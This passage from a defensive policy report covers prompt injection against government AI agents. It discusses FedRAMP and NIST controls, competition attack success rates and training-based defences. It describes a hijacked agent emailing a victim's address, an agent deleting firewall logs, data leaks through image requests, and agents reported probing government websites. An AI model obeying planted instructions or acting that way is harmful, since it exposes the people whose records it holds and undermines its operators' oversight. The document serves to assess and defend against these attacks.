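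Input validation was meant for a problem much like prompt injection. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-10* reproduces NIST's warning that attackers can insert commands into the structured messages programs send each other, and its advice to screen input so that content isn't "unintentionally interpreted as commands". Such screening works well for database queries, but the office can't write similarly strict rules for applicants' letters without rejecting many honest letters.

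The audit controls can lead investigators to the wrong person. AU-10 requires "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed certain actions, which for FedRAMP include sending, changing and deleting data. After the man's attack, the office could prove that the agent sent the woman's address while working for a particular case worker. That record would be accurate, but it would make the innocent case worker look responsible unless the office had also kept the email and the agent's full context.

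Logs are also useful only if the agent can't alter them. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its broad file permissions allow it to. The guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs, a conventional remedy that works completely here.

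Incident reporting deadlines also help only if someone recognises the agent's email as a leak. Providers used to have one hour to report any security incident to FedRAMP. The deadline now depends on the service's certification class and on a severity rating from N1 to N5, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

The catalogue also requires penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with permission. These attacks could easily include hostile emails and poisoned tool descriptions, but the control lets the organisation decide how often to test and which components to cover. A provider could therefore pass a thorough test of its servers and logins without anyone attempting a prompt injection.

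### How FedRAMP certifies AI services

On 4 May 2026, FedRAMP renamed its authorizations "certifications" and replaced its impact levels with classes, according to its public change log. Classes B, C and D roughly correspond to the old Low, Moderate and High levels, and Class A is a new entry level.

The programme has also opened a faster route called 20x, in which providers supply measurable evidence of their security instead of long written descriptions. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that the route would open to all providers on 3 August for Class A and on 31 August for Classes B and C. The older route will close to new applications on 11 June 2027. The 20x route does not yet cover Class D, but on 15 October 2026 FedRAMP published proposed requirements for a pilot.

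Under 20x, a provider must show that it meets a list of security goals. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) listed 46 after its update of 31 October, and none mentions AI, language models or prompts. Several would still limit what an injection could do. Providers must review whether each user or device "can only access the resources they need", whether accounts used by software authenticate securely, and whether systems restrict outgoing traffic. But the benefits agent needs every case file to do its job as the office has defined it, so a reviewer could fairly conclude that it meets the goal on access.

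FedRAMP could add an indicator for prompt injection in this format, for example by requiring providers to report an attack success rate on a standard set of tests. But it would have to decide which tools the test agent should have, because a provider can't know which records and mailboxes each agency will connect.

FedRAMP (2025) began giving priority to certain AI services on 18 August 2025. To qualify, a service had to offer a conversational AI for routine use by federal workers, with business features such as single sign-on and role-based access. It also needed either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's Chief Information Officers Council. Finally, it had to be on a government purchasing schedule and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

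One criterion on data leaks required providers to guarantee that information a model learned from a customer's data would not leave that customer's environment without permission. This addresses the risk of a model trained on one agency's files revealing them to someone else. It doesn't stop an agent from opening a file during an ordinary task and emailing it out, and no criterion covered prompt injection.

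ChatGPT Enterprise joined the priority list on 2 September 2025 and was still the only service on it in mid-2026. Priority gave a provider extra help from FedRAMP, an exemption from the usual submission window, and a chance to join the second 20x pilot, which FedRAMP (2026) restricted to a few groups of providers between November 2025 and March 2026. Any provider can now apply for Class B or C, so priority is probably much less useful.

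*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) gives the status of the main AI products as of 3 November 2026. Perplexity, an AI search company, had just become the first provider to earn Class C under the full 20x rules. ChatGPT had a Class C certification from the pilot, Google's Gemini for Government had a Class B certification, and Anthropic had started the process. An office that holds payment records and home addresses would probably want at least Class C, but it would learn little from the class about how well a product resists injection.

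### Where connectors fall

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) defines what a certification covers. The provider must include everything likely to handle federal customer data or affect its security, and must document how information flows through the service. Third-party resources that meet this test don't have to be certified themselves, but the provider must explain how it uses them, why it needs them and how it reduces the risk to federal data.

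These rules have different consequences depending on who connects a tool to the agent:

- If the provider builds an employer-checking service into its product, it has to document that service. Since 2 November 2026, FedRAMP's public marketplace has shown such third-party resources on each product's page, with certified and uncertified ones listed separately. An office can therefore see some of its suppliers' suppliers before it buys.
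- If the office adds the same service itself, the provider's documents may not mention it. The office would have to examine the connection in its own review, because the agency and not FedRAMP grants the final permission to operate a system. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a preview of the new rules, requires agencies to send FedRAMP a copy of that decision.
- If a case worker installs a connector on an office computer, it may fall outside FedRAMP altogether. The programme doesn't cover software that a provider delivers separately for agencies to install and run on their own systems. (FedRAMP's examples of such software include "agents", but this is the older meaning of the word, a small program that runs on a user's machine.)

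An office could build an agent from a certified model, a certified mailbox and a certified database without anyone having assessed the agent as a whole. Each provider can show that its own service protects the data it holds, but the path from the mailbox through the model to the database, and back out by email, exists only in the office's configuration.

Monitoring can have the same gap. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that an agent's tools may operate outside what the system monitors. The log might then show that the agent called the employer-checking service but not what the service did with the data.

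### What the government versions can do

Government versions of AI products often start with fewer features than the commercial ones, which limits the damage an injection can do, though this protection may not last. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* had a short feature list in October 2026, with only chat on the web, a desktop app for some customers, and a command-line coding tool for programmers.

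By late November, the OpenAI page listed many more functions for the desktop version, including automations, plug-ins and a "work mode", while the web version still offered only chat. An office that reviewed the product in October and not since could easily underestimate what its agent can now do. OpenAI aims to bring the government service as close as possible to the commercial one. According to OpenAI's instructions, which specifically mention FedRAMP workspaces, administrators can control which connected apps each group of staff may use.

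In late November 2026, ChatGPT for FedRAMP had only offline search, which uses pages that OpenAI has already copied and indexed, while Perplexity's certified service includes live web search. Two products certified in Class C can therefore expose an office to quite different attacks, though ChatGPT's certification dates from the pilot.

Offline search blocks an important way for data to leak, because an agent can't pass on an address in a web request that never reaches the attacker's site. But hostile text can still come in, because an attacker's page may be in the index. OpenAI also suggests that users who need current information review the source themselves and upload or paste the relevant material. This is sensible advice, but it brings live web content back into the agent's context, and a person skimming a page may miss text hidden in it.

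Microsoft's government versions of 365 Copilot had web search off by default in December 2025. That default removes one source of outside text, but Copilot still searches an employee's mail and files, so outside text can reach it through email.

Agencies build their own AI applications on Amazon Bedrock, so there is less of a standard product to assess. An agency might use it for a tool that summarises public documents or for an agent that issues payments. The agency's developers decide what the application reads and what it can do, and a certification of the platform can't show whether they decided well. The same applies to agents built on Google's Gemini models.

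### What isolation buys

Isolation reduces the number of possible leak paths, which stands at 24 for the benefits agent.

| Set-up | Outside sources | Stores | Ways out | Leak paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live web access | 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| Offline web search | 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| No web access | 2 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| No web access or outgoing email | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the web eliminates two-thirds of the paths, but not the easiest ones. The remaining eight begin with an applicant's email or uploaded document and end with an email from the office. The last row eliminates the direct leak paths by taking away the agent's ability to reply to applicants. (The count also assumes that the agent's answers can't load outside images.)

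Much government work consists of reading documents from outsiders. *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a comment to NIST from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, notes that federal agencies process enormous numbers of public submissions and contractor documents.

Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to get any data out. A company bidding for a contract could hide text in its proposal that leads an agent to rate it above its competitors. A lobbying group could do the same in comments on a proposed regulation, so that an agent summarising 50,000 of them exaggerates support for the group's position. Both attacks would work on a network with no outside connection if staff loaded the documents onto it.

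Records requests are even harder to isolate. A member of the public asks for documents, and the agency has to search its files and send back whatever the law allows. If an AI agent helps with this, its normal job includes reading a stranger's text and helping to send out government records. The agency can require a person to check every release, but it can't stop accepting requests or releasing records.

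How much isolation helps also depends on the setting. A public-facing chatbot takes text from anyone, so its users may be the attackers. The best protection is to give it access to little worth stealing. If it can read only public guidance and, after a secure login, the user's own file, an attacker who hijacks it gains almost nothing they couldn't already see. It can still give wrong advice, especially if an attacker can alter the guidance it reads.

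An unclassified staff platform like the benefits office's is more exposed. Its users are honest and have broad access, but the documents they work with come from outside. Turning off web access and separating the agent from systems it doesn't need both help, but staff will usually want it to read mail and search files. Those two features already supply two of the three conditions for data theft.

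A classified network is the most isolated, with no direct route to the public web. An outsider would find it much harder to steal data from one, because even a completely hijacked agent couldn't email it to them. FedRAMP doesn't apply to these networks, since by law it covers only services that process unclassified information, as FedRAMP's *Timeline* explains.

Classified networks still take in outside text. Intelligence analysts work with intercepted messages, foreign news and captured documents, and an adversary who expects them to collect a document can write it to manipulate the analysts' AI agent. The agent might leave a warning out of a summary or treat a false report as confirmed. It could also copy one programme's secrets into a report for staff cleared only for another, which would be a serious leak even if nothing left the network. Little is public about whether anything like this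 has happened, so these are reasonable inferences from how agents behave elsewhere, not documented cases.

### A new kind of risk or a familiar one?

Security specialists disagree about whether prompt injection calls for new rules or just careful use of existing ones. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors favour existing frameworks, arguing that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems" because they run on ordinary hardware and software and face many of the same threats as other systems. They say organisations should apply proven principles, such as giving each account as little access as possible and using several layers of defence, rather than treat AI security as a separate discipline.

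Other institutions take much the same approach. The *SAFE-AI Full Report* from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, selects controls based on NIST standards to address threats specific to AI. In July 2025, the US Defense Department published a guide to tailoring its cyber security risk management for AI (DoD, 2025).

The procurement scenario supports this view. The organisation gave its agent too much access, never reviewed it, and connected a tool without protecting it properly. Security staff made all these mistakes long before LLMs existed, and the usual remedies would have prevented most of the damage.

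FDD sees larger gaps, arguing that federal frameworks are designed for software that follows predefined instructions, whereas an agent decides for itself which tools to use. It says the SP 800-53 controls on access, identity, audit and supply chains lack adequate protections for agents. For example, it says that actions are difficult to attribute to anyone when agents create other agents. NIST is still writing versions of the SP 800-53 controls tailored to agents.

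FDD's argument about predefined instructions goes a little too far. SP 800-53 also governs human staff, who are unpredictable and easy to deceive, and it includes a control for handling incidents caused by insiders. A hijacked agent is much like a clerk who has fallen for a convincing letter. But besides using technical controls, an office checks its clerks' backgrounds, trains them and can dismiss them, and a clerk who discovers the trick can warn everyone else. An agent with no memory of the attack may fall for the same trick the next day, and so may every other agent running on the same model.

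The two sides differ mainly in how much they think existing controls leave uncovered. FDD accepts that none of the threats it describes is unique to agents, and it wants to update existing frameworks, not replace them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors accept that agents are harder to secure than traditional systems and that rules designed for people don't always work for them.

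The best test is whether strict use of the existing controls would have stopped a particular attack. It probably would have in the procurement scenario, but it would not have stopped the man who wrote to the benefits office, because the agent used only permissions that its job required. FDD says that most agent failures are "authority failures", in which the agent had permission to do something it should never have been allowed to do, but it gives no count to support this. The benefits agent doesn't fit that description neatly, because the office does want it to open files and send emails, just not in that combination.

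A mail tool that checked each recipient against the case file would prevent that combination. Such a rule would fit in the existing catalogue, but a standard review might not lead anyone to write it. The consequences of an injection are mostly familiar, but their cause is new enough that a competent reviewer following the usual list could miss it.

FDD proposes that federal penetration tests cover prompt injection, misuse of tools and poisoned memory, both before an agency first approves a system and after each significant model update. Retesting after updates matters because models change much faster than approvals do. In August 2026, agencies got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models through a version of ChatGPT Enterprise that already had FedRAMP authorization (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). A new model may resist injection better than the old one, or considerably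 worse, as Mistral's newer model did in the tool-poisoning tests. An agency would have to test the new model with its own tools and documents to find out.

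## How often attacks succeed in tests, and what has been seen in use

An agency testing its agent has to decide what to count. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that work, but one team may count every attempt, while another counts the scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. The result also depends on the attacker, because an agent that resists every attack on last year's list may still fail against someone who spends a week looking for its weaknesses.

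### The NIST experiment of January 2025

An early government experiment showed how much an attack's success depends on the attacker. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the January 2025 post that defined agent hijacking, used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the chat service Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent gets an ordinary task, and text it reads while doing that task contains instructions for a harmful one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task. CAISI's agent ran on the October 2024 upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the best models at resisting such attacks.

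The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then developed new attacks for this model on some of the workspace tasks and tested them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The model was the same in both tests and only the attack changed, so the lower rate was not due to an added defence.

The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker may not need to know much about an organisation's systems. The model is long out of date, so the 81% rate is weak evidence of the risk from current models. But the gap between the two figures is a good reason to distrust a low success rate measured only with a fixed list of known attacks.

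CAISI also spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and adding more serious attacks, such as sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, a 2026 paper on security benchmarks for agents, lists benchmark flaws and outdated tests among the main reasons results mislead. It also notes that an agent can get a high score by exploiting a weakness in the test environment instead of doing the task.

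An average success rate can also hide the attacks that matter most. CAISI tested five attack tasks separately, and their average success rate was 57%. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. This seldom worked, but a single success would do far more damage than many harmless emails. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program was both easy and dangerous.

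### Two public competitions

Researchers have also offered prizes to the public, because a few experts can try only a limited number of ideas. Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI, ran a competition with UK AISI in 2025. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attacks, or about 3.3%, got an agent to break its operator's policy, for instance by accessing data without authorisation or making an illicit payment.

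The researchers then collected some of the most damaging attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. Nearly all the agents broke their rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 queries. An attacker who starts with a collection of texts that have already worked therefore needs far fewer tries than one who starts from nothing.

The competition also included direct attacks, so the 3.3% is not a rate for hostile emails alone. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an example in which the user is the attacker and persuades a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records.

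Gray Swan's next competition covered only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. CAISI helped with the analysis, and several AI developers helped design the scenarios. Some of these developers had models in the test, but participants saw the models only under random names, so they couldn't favour one company.

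In one scenario, a user asked an agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controlled part of a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker had to get the agent to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an LLM judged whether the final answer concealed it. An attack usually had to pass both checks to count as successful.

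Over three weeks, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (about 3.2%) succeeded. Every model was successfully attacked at least once. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, participants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 and against Opus 4.5 in 13.

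Success depended less on the technique than on the model being attacked. The most effective technique, inserting text that looked like the model's own reasoning, worked 4.3% of the time, only about a third more often than the average attempt. Promises of reward and threats of punishment followed at 4.0%.

These rates could mislead an office in either direction. They may be too low because:

- **Failed drafts count as attempts.** Participants could try an attack, see the agent's response and decide not to submit it for scoring. Of the 67,634 attacks they did submit, 12.8% succeeded.
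- **Most attacks also had to stay hidden.** Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those met the other criteria. More robust models such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took it in 1% to 3% of attempts. If an agent emails a woman's address to her former partner, she is in danger even if the agent then tells the case worker.

On the other hand, the participants had advantages that a stranger writing to the benefits office would lack. They could read the whole conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which tool call they needed. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn. They didn't test attacks that build up over several turns, and switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, which may have made those models easier to fool.

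Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used tools such as email and shopping services, at a rate of 4.8%. The rate was 3.1% for agents that operated a computer through its screen and 2.5% for coding agents. The benefits agent belongs in the first group.

### Which models resist, and which attacks spread

More capable models are not reliably harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so models with higher scores tended to be slightly harder to attack. But with so few models, a correlation at least that strong would appear by chance about 30% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

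The developer's training methods seem to matter more than a model's size. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, attacks succeeded less often against the larger models, at rates of 1.3% for Haiku, 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. All three did much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zou and colleagues also found little connection between a model's resistance and its size, its capability or the computing power it used to answer. An agency therefore can't substitute a general ranking of models for a security test. CAISI draws a similar conclusion, and in its own tests DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than the leading American ones.

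After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, plus two that had not taken part. Attacks transferred mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. Those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

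An office can't rely on keeping its choice of model secret to stay safe, because an attacker can develop a text against the most robust model available and expect it to work on many others. However, only 44 of the retested attacks came from Opus 4.5, and on some models they failed more than half the time. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), Gray Swan's summary for the public, therefore goes a little too far in concluding that someone who cracks the most robust model can probably crack everything.

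Some attacks also needed very little rewriting. One template, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. One participant wrote all 63 versions of it in the sample. One skilled person can therefore greatly affect a competition's results, and could affect real offices similarly by selling or publishing a template.

Attacks succeed less often against newer models. In the retest, 16% of the attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside injection benchmark from Gray Swan. The competition has continued with new rounds, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. In November, Gray Swan was running a three-week contest to attack agents as companies deploy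 them, with their surrounding software. Its results should be more useful to an agency than tests of a model in a simulated office.

### What repeated attempts add up to

The earlier example of an attacker who sends 100 emails is one case of a general formula. If each of $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

The table applies this to three models from the 2026 competition.

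| Model | One attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 59% | 99% | almost 100% |

Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can be wrong in both directions.

Assuming that attempts are independent gives too high a success rate when an attacker keeps repeating an attack that the model reliably ignores. When CAISI tried each of its five harmful tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to almost 100%. Success rates differed greatly between tasks, and repetition adds little where an attack nearly always works or nearly always fails.

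This error has a general form. Suppose there are $m$ scenarios, scenario $i$ has its own success probability $p_i$, and the average of these probabilities is $\bar{p}$. Even if repeated attempts within each scenario are independent,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1 - (1 - p_i)^k\right] \le 1 - (1 - \bar{p})^k.$$

The left side is the true average after $k$ attempts, and the right side is the formula's prediction from the average rate. If attacks always succeed in half the scenarios and never succeed in the other half, the success rate is 50% after one attempt and still 50% after a thousand.

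The competition's results fit this pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of about 320 for each of the 37 scenarios. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success in every scenario, they would be expected to break about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Participants could choose which scenarios to attack and may have concentrated on a few, which could explain part of the difference.

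Anthropic's own tests of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, show the same effect. VentureBeat reports that when the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface, without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached that level after about eight.

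The formula underestimates attackers who learn from failed attempts, because they can change the text, drop hopeless approaches and move to easier targets. A text that has worked once is also much more likely to work again. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half worked a second time. An attacker might need hundreds of attempts for the first success against such a model, but only one or two for the next.

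If the office's agent runs on a publicly available model, an attacker can also set up a similar agent, make the 200 attempts there and email the office only the version that worked. Limiting the number of messages from each sender would not stop this, although it would help against someone who practises on the office's own agent.

### Why developers' figures are hard to compare

AI developers publish their own prompt injection test results, usually in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers OpenAI's results from August 2026, and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) covers those from October. The figures for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 come from a summary of the Fable 5 system card by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). SecurityWeek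 reported the Gemini result.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct attacks | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% |
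| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Email, adaptive attack | 53.6% |

None of these figures describes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the companies' newest models.

The table can't show which company's models are safest, because each company ran a different test. Gemini 2.5's high rate comes from a test with an automated attack that writes many texts, tries them on the model and refines the promising ones. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* says the company first builds the strongest attack it can and then measures how often the finished text works. In the Gray Swan competition, the success rate included every failed draft, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 8.5%. When the researchers reran only attacks that had already succeeded on some model, the rate was 45%, much closer to Google's figure.

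Google's attacker also has a harder job in one respect than Gray Swan's participants, who could read the conversation first. Google's attacker knows nothing about the conversation, so the text must extract private information whatever the user has been discussing.

Small differences in scoring matter too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study in which adaptive attacks beat many published defences, also used AgentDojo. Its human competitors scored only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, while its automated attacks needed the agent to complete only the attacker's task.

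Whether a success rate counts attempts or scenarios can matter even more than how success is scored. Anthropic's coding test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If a rate of 0.41% is the share of attempts that succeed, an attacker making 200 independent attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds within 200 attempts, the attacker fails in more than 99% of scenarios. Anyone quoting such a rate needs to state the unit.

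Attacks on the same model can succeed at very different rates depending on the setting and the surrounding software. Attacks on Opus 4.6 never worked in the coding test, but in the graphical test, attackers given 200 tries succeeded 78.6% of the time. Anthropic's additional safeguards cut that rate to 57.1%. An agency that saw only the coding result could badly underestimate the risk to an agent that fills in web forms.

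Comparisons within a single test are much safer. The attack success rates of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8 come from the same card, so it is reasonable to conclude that Fable 5 resisted coding attacks better. Concluding that Opus 4.8 was worse than Opus 4.6, which scored 0% on an earlier coding test, is riskier because Anthropic may have made the test harder in between. OpenAI's rate for indirect attacks fell from 3.77% to 2.87% in two months, a modest improvement if the test stayed the same.

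OpenAI's results also show why an agency should ask for the indirect rate. On GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect attacks succeeded about 75 times as often as direct ones. Staff at the benefits office do not want to attack their own agent, so the 0.05% direct rate is a poor measure of the office's main risk. TechRepublic adds that even the indirect figures measure attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

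Gray Swan gives developers the successful attacks on their own models, which they can use for training. This makes the models safer against those attacks, but improving scores on similar attacks over time may exaggerate how well the models would resist new ones. Gray Swan keeps some of its data back for this reason and designs new scenarios for later rounds.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

A test rate is the chance that an attack works once someone has tried it. To estimate the harm, an office would also need to know how often people try. If the agent reads $n$ messages and documents a year, a share $h$ of them are hostile, and each hostile one succeeds with probability $p$, the expected number of successful attacks is

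$$n \times h \times p.$$

Suppose the benefits agent reads 250,000 items a year and one in 10,000 is hostile, which makes 25 attacks a year. At a success rate of 0.5%, the office should expect one successful attack every eight years, and at 8.5%, about two a year. If one item in 100 were hostile, successful attacks would be 100 times as frequent. Researchers have measured the success rate many times, but hardly anything is public about the share of hostile items a government office receives.

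In late April 2026, researchers at Google and the security company Forcepoint reported that attackers were using indirect injection against AI systems in real use. *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026) describes attackers hiding instructions in web pages, documents and emails to steal data and login credentials.

This is more serious evidence than a laboratory test, but Freestone names no victim and gives no number of attempts or thefts. A hostile passage on a web page proves only that someone tried, not that an agent read the passage, obeyed it, and had both the data and a way to send it out. Freestone is an executive at Kiteworks, which sells the kind of data controls that the article recommends.

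Freestone links the findings to several flaws in commercial products. Noma Security disclosed one of them, called GrafanaGhost, in April 2026. Researchers put instructions into web addresses that the monitoring software Grafana saved in its logs. Grafana's AI assistant read the logs, followed the instructions and sent out customer records through image requests, much as Copilot did in EchoLeak. Grafana's developers have fixed the flaw. This was a demonstration rather than a theft, but it shows that hostile text can come in through a log file, which few people would expect to contain text from outsiders.

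The article's broader claim, that "defensive training cannot win", relies on old evidence. It cites jailbreak studies from 2023 and a 2024 benchmark called InjecAgent, in which ordinary injections worked on GPT-4 24% of the time and stronger ones worked 47% of the time. Newer models have done much better in many tests. They still fail sometimes, which justifies limits outside the model but doesn't show that training is useless.

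Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for prompt injection attacks on AI agents. Such tools would let people with little skill use attacks that others have refined, and the competition showed how widely a good template can work. But a tool under development is evidence only of intent, and its sellers have reason to exaggerate how well it works.

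The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that supports US state, local, tribal and territorial governments on security, warned them in *Prompt Injections* (March 2026) that injection was "likely an increasing threat". It said this was because these governments have widely adopted generative AI, the technology is susceptible, and attackers intend to target it. It also said attackers were already testing injections to steal information and gain access to systems. The warning was based on public reporting, so it doesn't show that the Center had seen such attacks on its own members.

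### No confirmed case against a government agent

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public, confirmed case of a prompt injection against a government's own AI agent. Recent news about agents and government systems has mostly concerned agents targeting government websites, rather than attacks on government agents. DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, reported in September that OpenAI's agents had gone after US government sites. A week later, Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Aimed SQL Injection at US and Canadian Government Sites*, described hacking attempts on the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada. The agents appeared to be looking for public data, and researchers linked some of them to OpenAI.

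The lack of public reports could have several explanations. There may have been few attacks, or few agents worth attacking, since government versions of AI products often start with limited features. Some attacks may have succeeded without anyone noticing because the logs looked normal. An agency that discovers an attack may also not want to publish it, especially before the flaw is fixed.

A rough calculation shows how many successful attacks could plausibly have occurred without any becoming public. Suppose each successful attack has a probability $q$ of becoming public, which requires someone to notice it, recognise it as an injection and disclose it. If disclosures are independent, the probability that none of $n$ successful attacks becomes public is $(1 - q)^n$. With $q$ at 5%, that probability is about 60% for ten attacks and 0.6% for 100.

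The lack of public reports is therefore decent evidence that there haven't been hundreds of successful attacks, but very weak evidence that there haven't been ten. Even the first conclusion depends on a guess about $q$. If only one successful attack in 1,000 became public, there would be about a 90% chance that none of 100 such attacks would be reported. An attack that reveals one person's address to one other person may well be that hard to discover.

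Agencies could get a first estimate of how often attacks are attempted by searching the emails, uploads and web pages their agents have already read for text addressed to an AI. This would include failed attacks, which a count of known breaches leaves out. It would still miss deceptive messages that contain no such text, such as one from a woman's former partner who poses as her and asks the office to update her address.

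## Defences in the model and at its input

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in outside text. An office's own software can mark, screen or strip that text before the model reads it, or check each tool call before carrying it out. All these methods can lower the share of attacks that succeed on at least some tests with a fixed set of attacks. Most do far worse against an attacker who knows which defence is in use, and none can reliably distinguish false information from true.

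### Training the model to rank its instructions

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks text by its source, and training models to follow the higher-ranked text when there is a conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) lists four levels in the current ranking, from highest to lowest: the model provider's rules, the application developer's rules, the user's request, and tool results. At the benefits office, the office's rules are on the second level, the case worker's request on the third, and an applicant's email on the fourth.

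Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses and $C_i$ the set of responses that obey the instructions at level $i$. Going down the levels, the policy is

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some response satisfies both,} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The model should therefore follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with all higher-ranked ones. When the man asks for the woman's contact details, his request conflicts with the office's rule about discussing only an applicant's own case, so the model should ignore it. But if he poses as her and asks the agent to record a new address, no rule forbids the update, so the model would follow the instruction under this formula.

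To train this behaviour, Guo and colleagues had an attacking model write low-ranked messages, test them on the model in training and revise them. A short program then checked whether each response had kept the higher-ranked rule, such as never revealing a PIN. The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average pass rate across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its pass rate against people who adapted their attacks from 63.8% to 88.2%. It had little effect on science and mathematics scores, but the share of chat comparisons the model won against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

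OpenAI has since built a dedicated attacking model, described in *GPT-Red* (2026), and used it to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI says it trained the attacker with as much computing power as it used for some of its largest post-training runs. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a test of direct injection, though direct injection isn't the benefits office's main risk.

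The hierarchy also depends on software giving each text the right label. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training gives more influence to any text with a privileged label. If the benefits office's software copied the agent's saved notes into the operator's rules, a planted note would gain the authority of those rules. Models also learn fewer than five levels, according to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), so a manager's memo and a stranger's email may have the same rank if both arrive as tool results. Even with correct labels, the model may violate the hierarchy, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which commercial models did.

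### Marking outside text as data

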